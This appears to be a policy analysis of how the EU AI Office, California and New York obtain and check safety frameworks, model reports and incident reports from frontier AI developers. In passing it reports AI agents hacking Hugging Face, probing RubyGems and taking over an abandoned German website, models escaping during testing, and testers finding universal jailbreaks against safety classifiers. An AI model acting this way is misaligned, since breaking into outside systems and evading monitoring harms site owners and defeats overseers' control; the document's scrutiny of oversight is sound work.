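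Mandatory disclosure still makes it harder for a company to publish nothing. xAI missed its own deadlines for a safety framework in 2025 and lost little as a result. A large developer in California that published no framework today would be breaking the law, and the attorney general wouldn't need to prove that anyone was harmed. But requiring a framework doesn't show whether its contents are true. To check that, California needs the audits that it dropped in 2025 and Illinois adopted a year later.

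## The European Union's power to demand safety documents

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand the evidence behind an AI company's safety report and run its own tests on the model, whereas the California agency that receives companies' safety reports has to accept whatever they file. The office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. But companies send most of this material only to the AI Office, so the public sees very little of it.

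### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, must document how it built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level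 or learning that it will. It must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

The Act leaves most of the details to a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

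### The three documents in the Code of Practice

| Document | Main contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The levels of risk the company recognises and its reasons for choosing them; the safeguards planned for each; when it expects to reach the next level; who is responsible | Finished within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release; sent to the AI Office within five business days of that |
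| Model report | The model's abilities and uses; the risk assessment, tests and safeguards; the reasons for releasing it; reports from outside evaluators | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the company files an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith |
| Serious-incident report | What happened and when; who was harmed; the model's part in it; the cause and the company's response | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |

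The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report can be short, because the company must update it at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The model report is the most useful of the three because it requires the company to justify its decision to release the model. If the Code had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google would have had to file a full report by 15 April, about two weeks before it published its results on dangerous capabilities. But Google could have filed the report privately, so the journalists asking for it might still not have seen it.

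### Why Meta refused to sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act. Article 55, for example, lets a company do its own adversarial testing, while signatories to the Code are generally expected to have independent evaluators test the model as well. But a voluntary code can reasonably set stricter terms than a statute, since a company that objects can decline to sign.

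xAI said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach, and considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. Its objections therefore had little to do with the safety documents.

Meta still has to meet every duty in the Act. It must assess its models' risks, report serious incidents, answer the AI Office's questions and persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to have met the requirements of its three chapters some other way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company that hasn't signed could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that such a company may receive more requests for information.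 xAI also has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate for the chapters on transparency and copyright.

### The AI Office's powers, in order

The AI Office would rather talk first. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "technical compliance dialogues" are its first choice for checking compliance and clarifying questions. If they fail, it has four formal powers:

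1. **Request documents (Article 91).** The Office can ask for the documents the Act requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code.
3. **Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
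4. **Fine the provider (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. California's is $1 million per violation.

The Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer a request, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports, though usually not straight away. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second and fine the company if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine a company for sending misleading information or denying the Office access to a model.

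A 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change the starting date for these powers. According to the European Commission, it delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules do not cover general-purpose models themselves. The original Act gave providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

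The Commission has also drafted procedural rules that would normally give it five years to fine a company, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A company would therefore gain little by delaying its answers to run out the time.

### What the Office had asked for by December 2026

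In May 2026, Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask about its Mythos model and request access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic could have refused at that point.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. News reports soon gave the number of recipients as more than 30, which makes the safety inquiry sound bigger than it was. Those companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. According to Euractiv, the safety questions covered four subjects:

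- how the company stops people, or an AI, from stealing its models
- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The answers to these questions should include facts that model cards often omit, such as what evaluators weren't allowed to see. The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's hacking incidents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

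The Commission later asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Casar and his colleagues had asked both companies in August how often their models had exceeded their limits, and neither gave a count, but the companies can't avoid the Commission's questions as easily.

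Both companies have replied, and the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public sign that the Office has evaluated a model, ordered a change or fined anyone under its new powers. In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models and told AI companies to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

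### The incidents OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. If he is right, the regulator found out no earlier than the public.

OpenAI filed no official report on another incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

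Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used an abandoned German website as a message board. When reporters asked about it on or shortly before 8 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report" (The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026)). Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face, or one filed by somebody else.

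OpenAI may not have broken the law in either case. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. A message board on an abandoned website doesn't obviously fit that definition. The Code is clearer about hacking because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company still has to decide whether a breach was serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

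A company that is unsure whether to report an incident should report it anyway. Under the Commission's template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office can judge how serious an incident is only if it hears about it. The EU could make this easier by requiring a brief notice whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, even if there is no known damage.

### Whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested

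OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the attacks happened, and the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. The companies could argue that it doesn't, and that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when its power to fine began.

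The Commission's best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, treating the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strong if the company later released the model in Europe. It is weaker if the company never did, although a recital to the Act (a passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties) supports applying the rules to every model with systemic risk.

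Both companies also promised in the Code to assess risks throughout a model's life. The Commission can't fine a company just for breaking the Code, but it can treat the broken promise as evidence that the company didn't comply with the Act.

### Models used only inside a company

The same problem affects models that a company uses for its own research. The table draws on Charnock and colleagues, who compared the rules.

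| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must describe | How it uses a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | How it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, with summaries of its assessments | Much the same as in California |
| When | In the model report, due at release | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summaries every three months |
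| Who reads the details | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services |
| What the public can read | A summary at most | The general approach, in the safety framework | The general approach, in the safety framework |

The American laws are better on timing. If a developer used a powerful model internally for a year before releasing it, the Code would not require a model report until the end of that year. Serious-incident reports partly fill this gap because they cover a model's whole life, but the AI Office receives them only after something has gone wrong.

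Charnock and colleagues also found that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose. They would start with four:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it would do about them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it uses
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

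The last is the best because it is a number regulators can track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, the company would be giving its current model control over its next one, whatever it had promised in its framework. Charnock and colleagues admit that the figure could reveal gaps in oversight, and think it may belong in a private report. They want companies to report at least every 90 days, and sooner if their internal use changes significantly.

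Companies could publish more about their safety measures than they do. Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos for misalignment before letting staff use it widely. The disclosure gave the public some information about the company's caution without helping anyone attack the model.

### The case for filing in confidence

A company can give a regulator details that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine non-public versions of the classifiers that screen their models' inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks" that work on many kinds of requests, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. If the companies had published this material, attackers could have found those weaknesses first.

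Companies may also be more candid in private. A manager who expects journalists to read a report will probably cut any account of what nearly went wrong. Charnock and colleagues add that public reports could let a company excuse weak practices by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones. But publication also lets critics point to competitors with better practices, as PauseAI and the scorecards have done.

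### The case against it

If only the AI Office reads the reports, outsiders can't tell whether it reads them well. Soares reported in July that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. METR used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. The Office's safety team could run about 15 reviews of that depth at once if it did nothing else. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

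Pour Demain and other groups also complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already gives the Office the legal power to do much of this, so it mainly lacks people and equipment.

Secrecy also makes it hard to see whether the Office is giving in to political pressure. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. If the Office decides not to investigate OpenAI or Anthropic, the public will have no way to tell whether their answers were good or the Commission feared a trade dispute.

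Two partial checks exist, but neither lets the public judge the Office's work. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to a systemic risk. Staff who know their company's report is wrong can tell the Office through its confidential whistleblower tool.

The EU could publish far more than it does and still keep the dangerous details confidential. The Office could list which companies have filed a framework, which models have a report, how many incidents each company has reported and whether the Office has repeated any of the tests. None of this would help an attacker or a competitor much. The Commission has already disclosed one such fact by confirming that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems. Ofcom refused to give similar information about X's risk assessment.

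The Code currently asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. That condition is too easy to avoid, since the company first judges what is necessary. Europeans can still read the frameworks that California makes large developers publish. The AI Office can compare those with the full versions it receives, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report, but it would have to be willing to tell the public when they don't match.
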